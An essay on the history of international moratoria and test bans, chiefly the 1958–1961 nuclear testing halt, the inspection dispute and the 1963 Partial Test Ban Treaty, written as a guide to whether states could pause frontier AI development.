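# International moratoria and test bans as models for pausing frontier AI

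## What a moratorium is and how to judge one

A moratorium is an agreed or declared halt to an activity, often for a limited time. It leaves in place the equipment and knowledge needed for the activity. Governments have halted nuclear test explosions, commercial whaling and mining in Antarctica, and the United Nations has issued a declaration against human cloning. These cases have drawn new attention because some researchers and campaigners want an AI pause, a halt to training or developing AI models above some limit. The pause would apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

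The older agreements are relevant to that proposal because they can help show whether states have ever stopped doing something they could do and wanted to do. Even clear evidence that they have would not show that they could pause frontier AI, because those states may have given up very little or may have had ways of monitoring one another that AI development does not offer.

### Halts, bans and declarations

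A state that stops testing nuclear weapons keeps its warheads, its laboratories and the people who can design more, whereas a state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 must destroy its chemical weapons. A halt is easier to accept than a ban on possession because a government can start again if the arrangement fails, but its rivals also know that it can. In *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?*, a 2024 commentary for the Singapore institute RSIS, Simon Cleobury raised the case of a country that observes a testing moratorium while secretly building up its capacity to test, intending to revoke the moratorium later.

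In arms control, a moratorium is usually one state's voluntary suspension of testing, producing or deploying a weapon. It is politically but not legally binding, the state can withdraw it at any time, and it rarely includes any means of verification. Even so, Cleobury thinks a long-standing moratorium has force, because breaking it becomes more politically damaging over the years.

Other halts are legally binding. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states or international organisations that creates rights and duties under international law, whatever its title. Governments often choose the title "declaration" to show that they are stating an aspiration and accepting no obligation, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992. But some declarations are treaties, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong.

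A state that signs a treaty must usually ratify it to become a party. Ratifying means formally consenting to be bound, commonly after domestic approval. Until then, a signatory need only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The treaty must also enter into force, and its text may require a certain number of ratifications, or ratification by particular states, before it does.

Some agreements let a member state file a formal objection, which exempts it from a rule the others have adopted without requiring it to leave the agreement. Under the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), three-quarters of the members voting can change the whaling rules, and a change takes effect after ninety days unless a government objects. One objection delays the change for all members by another ninety days, during which other governments may also object. The change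 then applies to every member except the objectors, who remain exempt until they withdraw their objections.

A withdrawal clause sets out how a party may leave an agreement altogether and how much notice it must give. Under the whaling convention, a government that gives notice by 1 January can leave on 30 June of the same year. Any other member that gives notice within a month of learning of that notice can leave on the same day.

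Verification covers the arrangements by which parties check one another's compliance. Its purpose, according to UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security*, a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, is to give parties confidence that surrendering a capability will improve their security and not damage it. States have two main ways of checking:

- National technical means are a state's own remote sensors, such as satellites and seismometers, which it uses without entering the other state's territory. They have blind spots. Satellites can count missiles and bombers, as Citizendium's *National technical means of verification* explains, but they cannot look inside and count the warheads.
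- On-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to the place where they suspect a breach. Arms control agreements also provide for routine visits on a schedule; *Verification and implementation*, a chapter of an online course on arms control, calls the unscheduled kind that follows a suspicion a challenge inspection.

### Detectability and durability

Detectability is how likely other parties are to notice a breach, and be sure it is one, in time to respond. It depends largely on exactly what the rule forbids. Cleobury thinks a nuclear test would be obvious, but it is hard to know whether the countries that have declared a halt to making fissile material (the uranium or plutonium for weapons) have really stopped.

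Oil tankers offer a cleaner comparison, because governments tried two rules against the same harm. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) retells the history. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks cost money and reduced cargo space. Port authorities could check for a certificate and detain any ship without one, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

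Detecting violations achieves little if no one responds to them. The naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington in the early 1920s limited the size of warships, and several navies built ships over the limits. According to the historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics hindered a response to those that American officials knew about or suspected.

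Durability is how long an agreement keeps restraining states that would gain by breaking it. Age alone is a poor measure, since a rule against something nobody wants to do can last indefinitely. The useful evidence comes from times when a party had a reason to leave, such as a new technology, a rival's breach, a change of government, or a rise in the price of the forbidden good.

### Depth

The third measure, depth, is how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues gave this definition in response to scholars they called the managerial school, including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young. Those scholars had found that states generally comply with their treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them. They concluded that breaches mostly come from vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and that consultation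 and assistance work better than punishment.

Downs and colleagues accepted the finding of high compliance but disagreed with the lesson drawn from it. States choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to be broken. High compliance may therefore show only that the treaty required little. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces.

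They backed this with a model of two states that each set a tariff of 100 percent when no treaty exists. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. If one cheats, the other drops the treaty for some number of periods, T. Let C be a state's payoff in each period of compliance, D its payoff in the period when it cheats, N its payoff when both have gone back to high tariffs, and δ the weight that it gives to the next period relative to the present one. Cheating then does not pay as long as

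D − C ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ) × (C − N).

The left side is the one-time gain from cheating, and the right side is the loss from the punishment. As the treaty requires larger cuts, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of keeping the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. But lengthening the punishment can increase the loss only up to a limit. With δ at 0.95, the value they used, the first bracket is about 1.85 for a two-period punishment and never exceeds 19, however long the punishment lasts. In their example, a two-period punishment is enough to sustain a 5 percent tariff cut, and no punishment of this kind can sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

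The record of arms control gave them some support. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze launchers for land-based missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. It also allowed both sides more missiles on submarines, an example of substitution, in which a restricted activity shifts into a form the agreement leaves legal. The follow-up agreement of 1979 allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Outside arms control, most of the cuts in chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol that required them.

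The argument has limits, several of which Downs and colleagues admitted. Measuring a treaty's depth requires a guess about what states would have done without it, and they called their own ways of estimating this, from the situation at signature or the trend before it, quite crude. Some deep agreements had no enforcement provisions. The START treaty of 1991 cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent, though they hesitated to count it because the Soviet Union, whose behaviour set the baseline, had ceased to exist. They also granted that changes in technology, prices and ideas had produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution together. Strictly, then, their argument shows only that good compliance with modest treaties is no guide to how a demanding one would fare. The American agreements they drew on include the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Antarctic Treaty,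 to which states later added the mining ban.

### How the question reached AI

People who feared disaster from AI long regarded slowing it down as hopeless. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts objected that the same people thought it reasonable to try to build a superhuman machine of perfect goodness. Her central historical claim was that restraint is common. She gave penicillin as an example of how weak economic pressure can be. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

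She made two arguments. The first is that nobody builds useless machines, and an AI that would probably destroy its makers is worse than useless, so no deep economic force pushes anyone to build it. If governments came to believe this, a pause would be shallow in the sense of Downs and colleagues, and correspondingly easy to keep. The second is that people have delayed or given up technologies with real value out of caution or ethical concern. Her list includes nuclear energy, trials of vaccines against strep A, which American regulators barred from the 1970s to the 2000s, and the cloning and genetic modification of humans. She described human cloning and genetic modification as barely pursued anywhere, without explicit coordination between countries. Only the second argument applies if governments still expect to gain from frontier AI, and she presented the value of the technologies on her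 list as a guess.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* set out to test the idea with case studies. It looks for situations in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The resulting list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, contained three investigated cases when it was last edited in October 2023.

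| Case | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberate cooling of the climate) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
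| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards take blame for harm they permit, but not for benefits they block |

In all three cases, restraint came from research taboos, national politics and regulators rather than from an international agreement of the kind an AI pause would need. Rick Korzekwa concluded from them in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (AI Impacts, 2023) that social norms can restrain a valuable technology, especially when enforceable regulation backs those norms. His main doubt was whether anyone had really been tempted to proceed. Earlier COVID-19 vaccines would have saved many lives, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna could have earned revenue from saving them. He expected the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering,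 which would make restraint harder.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, collected a wider range of cases. In online comments he put the number at about 160 candidates, many still in need of analysis. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, draws on this collection. Its examples include American, British and Soviet work on radiological weapons, a Japanese ban on firearms that lasted 250 years, and English sawmills that nobody mechanised for centuries because people wrongly believed Parliament had forbidden it. Maas was cautious about the lesson for AI. Past restraint was often helped by a long and uncertain path to any benefit, a single institution that controlled the work, or public aversion, and he judged all of these weak or missing for AI.

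### The selection problem

A count of such cases cannot yield a success rate, because that would require a list of every time states or companies were tempted by a technology, including the times they went ahead with it. AI Impacts found its candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, then chose promising examples to study. This method suits a study of how restraint works, but it deliberately looks for cases where restraint occurred.

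Agreements also leave texts, secretariats and archives. A failed negotiation leaves much less, and an idea that no government took up may leave nothing. Technologies that nobody much wanted further inflate the count of apparent restraint. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s to a taste for petrol engines as more masculine and better for touring, but weak batteries would explain it without any restraint. Grace wondered whether the weapons on her own list were simply not useful. AI Impacts lists chlorofluorocarbons among its plausible but uninvestigated cases, but Downs and colleagues took the reduction of the same chemicals as a sign of a shallow treaty.

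Maas saw an error in the opposite direction. People remember the weapons that states built but forget those that states considered and never built. When they come across an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. He is probably right that some restraint goes uncounted for this reason, but nobody knows how much, so we can't compare the sizes of the two errors.

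Restraint by one country also differs from restraint by all. By Maas's count, states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered, yet nuclear weapons still exist. The halts to nuclear testing, whaling and Antarctic mining are closer to what an AI pause would require, because rivals or competitors stopped together. These cases too drew attention because governments agreed, so their number doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. But they can show in detail how badly each government wanted to continue and what it did when it suspected another of cheating.

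## The voluntary halt to nuclear testing, 1958–1961, and the dispute over inspections

At the end of February 1954, American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the South Pacific. They expected a yield of 8 megatons, equal to 8 million tons of TNT, but got 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive fallout spread for hundreds of miles and fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of them died, and radiation certainly contributed to his death, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere.

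Fear of fallout turned testing into a political problem. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, denied that the tests harmed anyone, although its own studies had raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. President Dwight Eisenhower worried about his country's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his advisers in May 1954. But the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, and senior Pentagon officials believed that tests kept the United States ahead of the Soviet Union, and for four years Eisenhower did not overrule them.

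At the end of March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was stopping its nuclear tests. American diplomats guessed that Soviet leaders saw a ban as a way to keep more countries from building nuclear weapons without giving up much themselves. That same month a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe advised that the United States would probably lead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year, so a halt would also benefit the Americans by preserving their lead. The National Security Council discussed Bethe's findings for forty-five minutes, spending about forty on the military balance and five on how to detect a test, according to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history that draws on interviews with many of the participants.

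### How to detect a nuclear test

Before deciding on a halt, Eisenhower and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan agreed with Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to ask scientists whether a ban could be policed. The scientists met in Geneva in July and August 1958 as the Conference of Experts and examined four methods of detecting nuclear tests.

- Air sampling: aircraft or ground stations draw air through filters, and chemists look for the radioactive debris of an explosion. Debris is the only incontrovertible evidence of a nuclear test, but the wind has to carry it to a filter, and a deep underground blast can trap it in the rock.
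- Acoustic detection: an explosion in the air sends out a pressure wave, too low in pitch for people to hear, that sensitive gauges can record at great distances. Underwater microphones do the same job in the ocean.
- Electromagnetic detection: an explosion above ground gives off a short burst of radio waves. Receivers can pick it up, though lightning produces bursts that resemble it.
- Seismic detection: seismographs record the shaking of the ground. This was the only one of the four that could detect a blast deep underground.

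Earthquakes shake the ground too, so the seismic method had to tell them apart from explosions. The Western scientists trusted only one way of doing this, which was to look at the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes the rock outward on all sides, so the first movement at every station is a push away from the source. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, and the first movement is a push in some directions and a pull in others. One clear pull therefore rules out an explosion. But when a tremor is weak, background noise hides the first movement, and seismologists cannot say what caused it. Seismic records could show that a tremor was an earthquake, but proving that it was a bomb required someone to visit the site.

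The scientists also had to work out the signals of underground blasts of every size from a single American test, called Rainier. The Soviet delegates were consistently more optimistic than the Western ones about what seismographs could do, and the two sides measured tremors on different scales.

They then had to decide how many monitoring stations, or control posts, a ban would need. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. Western scientists estimated that such a network would identify 90 percent of 20-kiloton underground blasts (equal to 20,000 tons of TNT), half of 5-kiloton blasts and only 5 percent of 1-kiloton blasts. Two Americans calculated that identifying 90 percent of 1-kiloton blasts would take about 650 posts. Sir William Penney of Britain then presented a compromise of about 170 posts on land and several ships, which both sides accepted.

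According to Burr and Montford's summary of the agreed finding, a network of 170 posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton and nine in ten underground tests of five kilotons or more. Jacobson and Stein quote more cautious wording, under which the network would identify as natural about 90 percent of earthquakes on land that were as strong as a five-kiloton blast. Nobody could distinguish the remaining 20 to 100 earthquakes a year from underground explosions of that size.

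Much of the later trouble began with how the experts chose the size of the detection network. A network's size depends on how small a test it has to catch, and that depends on how much undetected cheating a government will tolerate. The American delegates had no instructions on how much to accept. Their leader, James Fisk, suggested a report describing the strengths and weaknesses of all three networks, but the Soviet side would agree only to a report with one. Fisk asked Washington whether the risk in Penney's plan was acceptable and got no answer. The scientists chose the network themselves, and its 170 to 180 posts on land and sea became the basis of negotiation for the next three years. They left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when to send inspectors.

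### The halt and its collapse

On 22 August 1958, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva on 31 October. All three countries rushed through last tests in September and October. The Soviet Union was still testing when the talks opened, and the moratorium began once it stopped.

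The three governments halted testing through public statements and signed no agreement. They built none of the 170 proposed monitoring posts and sent no inspectors, so each had to rely on its own instruments and spies to detect tests by the others. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower announced that the American commitment would expire on 31 December and that the United States would then be free to resume testing, but he chose not to while the talks went on.

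The talks came close to success in the spring of 1960. The negotiators agreed on the outline of a treaty banning all tests except small underground ones. The three powers would suspend those temporarily while their scientists studied how to detect them. Eisenhower, Khrushchev and Macmillan were to settle the length of the suspension and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union, and the summit collapsed.

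John F. Kennedy, who became president in January 1961, soon came under pressure to resume testing. In February the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged him to do so unless negotiators reached agreement within sixty days. By July a Gallup poll showed Americans in favour of resuming by more than two to one. Kennedy asked a panel of scientists under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky whether the Soviet Union might be testing in secret. They reported in August that it could have done so, but that they had no evidence either way. They also reported that the United States had no urgent technical need to test, and Kennedy kept to the halt.

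Khrushchev had told Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961 that the Soviet Union would not resume testing before the United States did. On 31 August the Soviet government announced that it would test, and the next day it exploded a bomb that American analysts put at about 150 kilotons. American acoustic sensors detected it almost at once. Kennedy and Macmillan proposed an immediate ban on atmospheric tests without international inspection, which Khrushchev rejected on 9 September. By then Kennedy had ordered underground tests in response to the third Soviet explosion. The first, on 15 September, yielded only 2.6 kilotons, and American atmospheric tests did not resume until April 1962. On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of at least 50 megatons. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

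### Why the unwritten halt failed

Neither side left the halt because it had caught the other cheating. American officials' suspicions of secret Soviet tests strengthened the case for resuming, but the Soviet Union ended the halt. Its announcement cited the tension over Germany and Berlin and nuclear tests by France, which had never joined the halt. France had exploded its fourth bomb that April, and Soviet negotiators had complained that their Western counterparts were doing nothing to restrain an ally.

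American officials considered whether the Soviet Union was testing on this scale to intimidate the West during the Berlin crisis. Khrushchev was threatening to sign a treaty with East Germany that would end the Western powers' rights in West Berlin, Kennedy was building up American forces, and in August the East Germans began to build the wall. But according to Jacobson and Stein, experts thought the preparations for the tests had taken at least six months and more likely a year or longer. They may have begun soon after the failure of the Paris summit, well before the crisis reached its height in the summer of 1961.

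Soviet officials also had military reasons to resume testing, unrelated to Berlin. Igor Usatchev, a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations, told an American colleague that the United States had carried out more than a hundred tests and the Soviet Union only 70. The true American figure was closer to 200. The American ambassador in Moscow thought the Soviet Union wanted more advanced warheads that needed less nuclear material. In September it also tested several intercontinental missiles. Khrushchev had told an American envoy that summer that his scientists and generals were pressing to test a 100-megaton bomb. The halt had preserved an American lead, as Bethe's panel had expected, so the Soviet Union had more to gain by ending it.

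The Berlin crisis therefore probably explains the date when Soviet testing resumed better than it explains the decision to resume. Jacobson and Stein point out that Khrushchev could have ordered the preparations early and made the final choice only shortly before the first explosion. In that case the crisis may have decided the matter, by making good relations with the West less valuable and a show of strength more so. It is hard to say more, since most of the evidence about Soviet motives comes from what Soviet officials told foreigners and how American officials interpreted it.

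Because the halt was informal, either side could leave it easily and with little notice. When Khrushchev ended it, he broke a promise to Kennedy but no treaty, and he gave one day's warning. The halt also favoured whichever government could better keep a secret. Kennedy made no large preparations to test because he believed that news of them would leak and that the world would take them as a decision to test. Soviet engineers could prepare without that risk. Cleobury described this danger in general terms, as a state observing a moratorium while it gets ready to end it.

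Better verification would have helped only if it had covered preparations for testing. The 170 posts were meant to catch secret explosions, but the Soviet government announced its tests in advance. In the summer of 1961, American negotiators proposed mutual inspections of test sites, by Soviet or neutral experts and by Americans, to show whether either side was preparing to test. Soviet officials called the idea impractical. A formal treaty with a notice period might have given the Americans time to prepare, though nothing suggests it would have changed Khrushchev's mind.

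The collapse of the moratorium made American officials unwilling to trust an informal halt again. According to the official history of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968), the Soviet resumption of testing in 1961 was the reason the United States kept rejecting proposals to suspend underground tests without a formal agreement.

### Bargaining over inspections

A formal agreement, however, depended on settling a dispute over inspections that began when the Geneva talks opened in late 1958 and outlasted the moratorium. The American negotiator Alexander Akalovsky recalled in an oral history collected by ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections, that if a seismograph showed a suspicious "wiggle", the Americans wanted the right to send a team to inspect the site. They saw no need for such visits after tests above ground, because fallout would reveal those.

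Soviet negotiators at first demanded what amounted to a veto over each inspection. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested a fixed annual number instead. He argued that it need not be large, because the mere possibility of an inspection would have a sobering effect. American officials wanted to inspect a fifth of the unexplained tremors above a certain strength on Soviet territory, or about 20 a year. In July 1960 the Soviet side offered three inspections a year.

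Some simple arithmetic, which assumes that inspectors choose sites at random, shows what the difference meant. Suppose that N tremors a year remain unexplained, that m of them are secret tests, and that inspectors visit k sites. The chance that they visit at least one test site is

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The American figures imply an N of about 100. A single secret test would then have a 20 percent chance of a visit under a quota of 20, a 7 percent chance under a quota of 7 and a 3 percent chance under a quota of 3. For a series of five tests, the chances would be about 68, 31 and 14 percent.

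Inspectors who reached the right site might still find no proof of a test. Harold Brown, a physicist who advised the American delegation, thought an inspection was very unlikely to succeed. But intelligence could direct inspectors to the most likely sites, and a government might not risk cheating even if the chance of exposure was modest. Eisenhower's officials accepted that no system would be perfect and wanted only enough risk of discovery to deter cheating.

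The share of unexplained tremors that inspectors can check depends on the number of tremors as much as on the number of visits. If the tremors fall by half, ten visits cover the same share as twenty did before. An error in the American data therefore raised the number of inspections the Americans thought they needed. In January 1959 Eisenhower's science advisers announced that new underground tests had shown earthquakes to be harder to tell from explosions than the Geneva experts had believed. Soviet delegates refused to reopen the technical questions. In July his science adviser told Eisenhower that inspectors would need to check about 1,715 tremors a year to have a real chance of catching tests below five kilotons, and Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible. But Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. As Burr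 and Montford recount, the work was so highly classified that several years passed before anyone found the error. In 1962 an American research programme called Vela found that there were fewer such tremors, and the Americans could then lower their demands.

| Date | Annual inspections sought by the United States and Britain | Annual inspections offered by the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
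| May 1961 | 12 to 20, depending on the number of tremors | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

Khrushchev revived his offer in December 1962, shortly after the Cuban missile crisis. He wrote to Kennedy that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean denied it, and Akalovsky, who had interpreted at the meeting, supported him. If Khrushchev believed Dean had said this, he thought he was accepting an American figure, but the Americans then asked for eight to ten.

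In private, the gap was smaller than the official positions suggested. Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five, if the two sides could agree on how inspectors would work. In talks in early 1963, the Americans therefore tried to settle what an inspection team could do before discussing numbers. James Goodby, one of the diplomats involved, explained in the ADST interviews that generous terms for each visit would have made it easier to persuade the Senate to accept fewer visits. Soviet negotiators refused to discuss the terms or any number above three. They were more flexible about automatic seismic stations, and Goodby took a *National Geographic* map to the Soviet mission and used crosses to mark the sites the Americans wanted. But the two sides still disagreed on the number of stations, with the Soviet side offering three on the territory of each nuclear power and the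 Western side asking for seven.

Technical need alone cannot explain a deadlock over so few inspections. By 1965 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency judged that, with better instruments, three inspections a year could do what seven would have done in 1963.

### Fear of cheating and fear of exposure

American officials feared that the Soviet Union would test small weapons underground undetected and gain on the United States. Some also saw inspection as a way to open up a closed society. Eisenhower spoke in 1959 of the value of getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union.

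Khrushchev told the British ambassador in March 1963 that Western scientists who asked for inspections were helping to bring in spies, and that he would not add a single visit to his offer. A few months earlier, his security service had caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had given Britain and the United States important information about Soviet strategic forces. Khrushchev gave a plainer reason for resisting inspections in his memoirs, where he wrote that if he had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

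Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, argued that the United States should accept imperfect verification. He judged some undetected cheating to be less dangerous than having no treaty, which would leave every country free to test. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and McNamara believed a comprehensive ban was necessary, though not sufficient, to deter them. He also expected a ban to favour the United States, because it would slow both American and Soviet weapons development and so preserve the American lead in small, powerful warheads.

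The Joint Chiefs disagreed because they thought seven inspections were too few to deter cheating, given the number of suspicious tremors, and the area open to each inspection was too small. They also objected to banning tests that nobody could detect, since the United States would obey while the Soviet Union could test in secret. Edward Teller, a physicist and former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, went further and argued that a state could conceal underground tests so well that no comprehensive ban would work.

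The Joint Chiefs had good reason to worry about secret Soviet tests, because a small test could teach weapon designers a good deal. But they had also told McNamara in April 1963 that the United States needed a vigorous programme of tests in every environment to stay ahead, an objection that more inspectors would not have answered.

Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, which would probably have rejected the treaty if the Joint Chiefs had opposed it. Goodby and most of his colleagues doubted that senators would accept three inspections, and many senators had serious reservations even about seven. In the spring of 1963 Khrushchev would not accept more than three, which was fewer than Kennedy could agree to. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments signed that August, avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests legal.

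## The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and the tests it left legal

The idea of a ban that left out underground tests was more than four years old when the three governments adopted it. In January 1959 John McCone, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested banning tests in the atmosphere and allowing them underground until negotiators had settled how to verify a wider ban. Burr and Montford recount that John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told him this was politically impossible because the Soviet Union could break off the talks and leave the United States with all the blame. Macmillan worried that allowing any kind of testing would give a loophole to countries that wanted their own bomb. In April Eisenhower proposed a similar ban anyway, on tests in the atmosphere up to a height of 50 kilometres. The Soviet government rejected it, saying it wanted a complete ban.

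The Americans proposed a partial ban again in 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev kept rejecting it until the late spring of 1963. By then the talks on inspections had failed, and the Cuban missile crisis had made both governments more eager for some kind of agreement. In a speech at American University in June, Kennedy called for an easing of tension, and Khrushchev praised the speech as the best by any president since Roosevelt. Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham went to Moscow to negotiate for the United States and Britain, and the three sides agreed on a text by late July.

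China gave both superpowers another motive. Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb and hoped a treaty would increase the pressure on China not to build one. Harriman thought Khrushchev, who was quarrelling with the Chinese leadership, wanted to use the treaty to isolate it. Kennedy had also told Harriman to find out whether the Soviet Union might join in action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev ignored the hints.

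### The terms

Article I of the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1963), as the agreement's official title begins, forbids each party to carry out any nuclear explosion in the air, in space or under water at any place under its jurisdiction or control. The ban covers peaceful explosions as well as weapon tests. It also forbids parties to encourage or take part in such explosions by anyone else.

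A second clause covers every other environment, which in practice means underground. It bans an explosion there only if radioactive debris leaves the territory of the state that set it off. A neighbouring country can check for a breach by using filters to collect debris from the air. The clause sets no minimum amount, so in principle a trace is enough to break it. It also favours large countries, where a leak has farther to travel before it reaches a border.

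The treaty has no article on verification and creates no inspectorate, monitoring posts or procedure for raising a suspected breach. Each government relies on its own national technical means of detection. These already worked well for tests in the air. American sensors had picked up the Soviet explosion of 1 September 1961 almost at once. Detection in space was less certain. Teller had warned in 1958 that the network designed by the Geneva experts might miss "interplanetary" tests, and a year later American officials were still studying how to detect explosions at high altitude.

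The treaty left underground tests legal, and those were the tests that might have required on-site inspections to verify. Khrushchev therefore didn't have to admit any foreign inspectors, and Kennedy could tell the Senate that the United States would detect most violations on its own.

The treaty has unlimited duration, but a party may withdraw on three months' notice to the others if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Three months is much longer than the single day's warning that Khrushchev gave in 1961, but it is still short compared with the time needed to prepare tests. The United States needed almost eight months after Khrushchev's warning to resume tests in the atmosphere. The treaty also does not stop a government from preparing before it gives notice.

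Any amendment to the treaty needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including the three original parties, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. Each of them could therefore block an extension of the ban to underground tests, although the preamble commits them to seek an end to all test explosions "for all time".

### The bargain with the Joint Chiefs

The Joint Chiefs, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate, approved it on condition that the White House met their demands for continued nuclear testing and expanded national technical means to monitor Soviet compliance, according to Burr and Montford. Under the treaty, testing could continue only underground.

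The second condition made the treaty easier to verify, but the first limited what it could achieve. To get the treaty ratified, Kennedy won the generals' support by agreeing to their terms for replacing the banned tests with permitted ones. Teller and the Republican right attacked the treaty, but the Senate approved it on 24 September 1963 by 80 votes to 19, well above the required two-thirds.

### Fewer tests in the air, more underground

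The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere. By Burr and Montford's count, 108 countries signed the treaty in the years that followed. France and China refused to sign, seeing it as superpower hypocrisy. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, fourteen months after the signing in Moscow, and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests up to 1980. France carried out 50 in the South Pacific between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s.

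Underground, the superpowers kept going. Between 1974 and 1990 each of them carried out another 300 or so underground tests, according to SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from a foreign policy institute in Berlin. Setting these figures side by side gives a rough idea of what the treaty changed:

| Period | Tests | Number | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1958 | American, Soviet and British, in the atmosphere | 231 | About 39 |
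| 1964–1980 | American, Soviet and British, in the atmosphere | 0 | 0 |
| 1964–1980 | French and Chinese, in the atmosphere | 73 | About 4 |
| 1974–1990 | American and Soviet, underground | About 600 | 35 to 38 |

The United States and the Soviet Union tested underground in the 1970s and 1980s about as often as they and Britain had tested in the air in the 1950s. The United States had carried out about 200 tests by the summer of 1961, and the two countries together carried out over 200 more in 1961 and 1962. By 1992 the American total had reached 1,054, so well over half of American tests must have come after the treaty.

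The treaty was a clear success for public health. In 2001 two American health agencies completed a study of the 1950s tests and tentatively concluded that their fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. The number of explosions is only a rough guide to fallout, since a large bomb produces far more than a small one, but the countries with the biggest testing programmes had stopped adding to the fallout.

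The treaty had much less effect on weapons development. Burr and Montford even conclude that it helped the superpowers develop their arsenals by making underground tests routine. That is hard to prove, as both countries could have tested underground without any treaty. But fallout had first made testing a political problem, and removing it probably made the remaining tests easier to defend.

Still, the superpowers gave up something. Underground tests cost more, and SWP describes them as only limited simulations of what a nuclear weapon does in the open air. Both governments were also still interested in atmospheric tests, having resumed them less than two years before the treaty. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the treaty therefore had some depth as a rule about where to test but very little as a restraint on the arms race. That weak restraint helps explain why the treaty lasted,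 since a government that wanted a new warhead could develop it underground and had little reason to leave.

The treaty also did little to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, though limiting it had been one of Kennedy's main reasons for wanting a ban. Some of his advisers had seen that a new nuclear power could develop its weapons by testing underground, but they "believed it was worth a try".

### From a size limit to a complete ban

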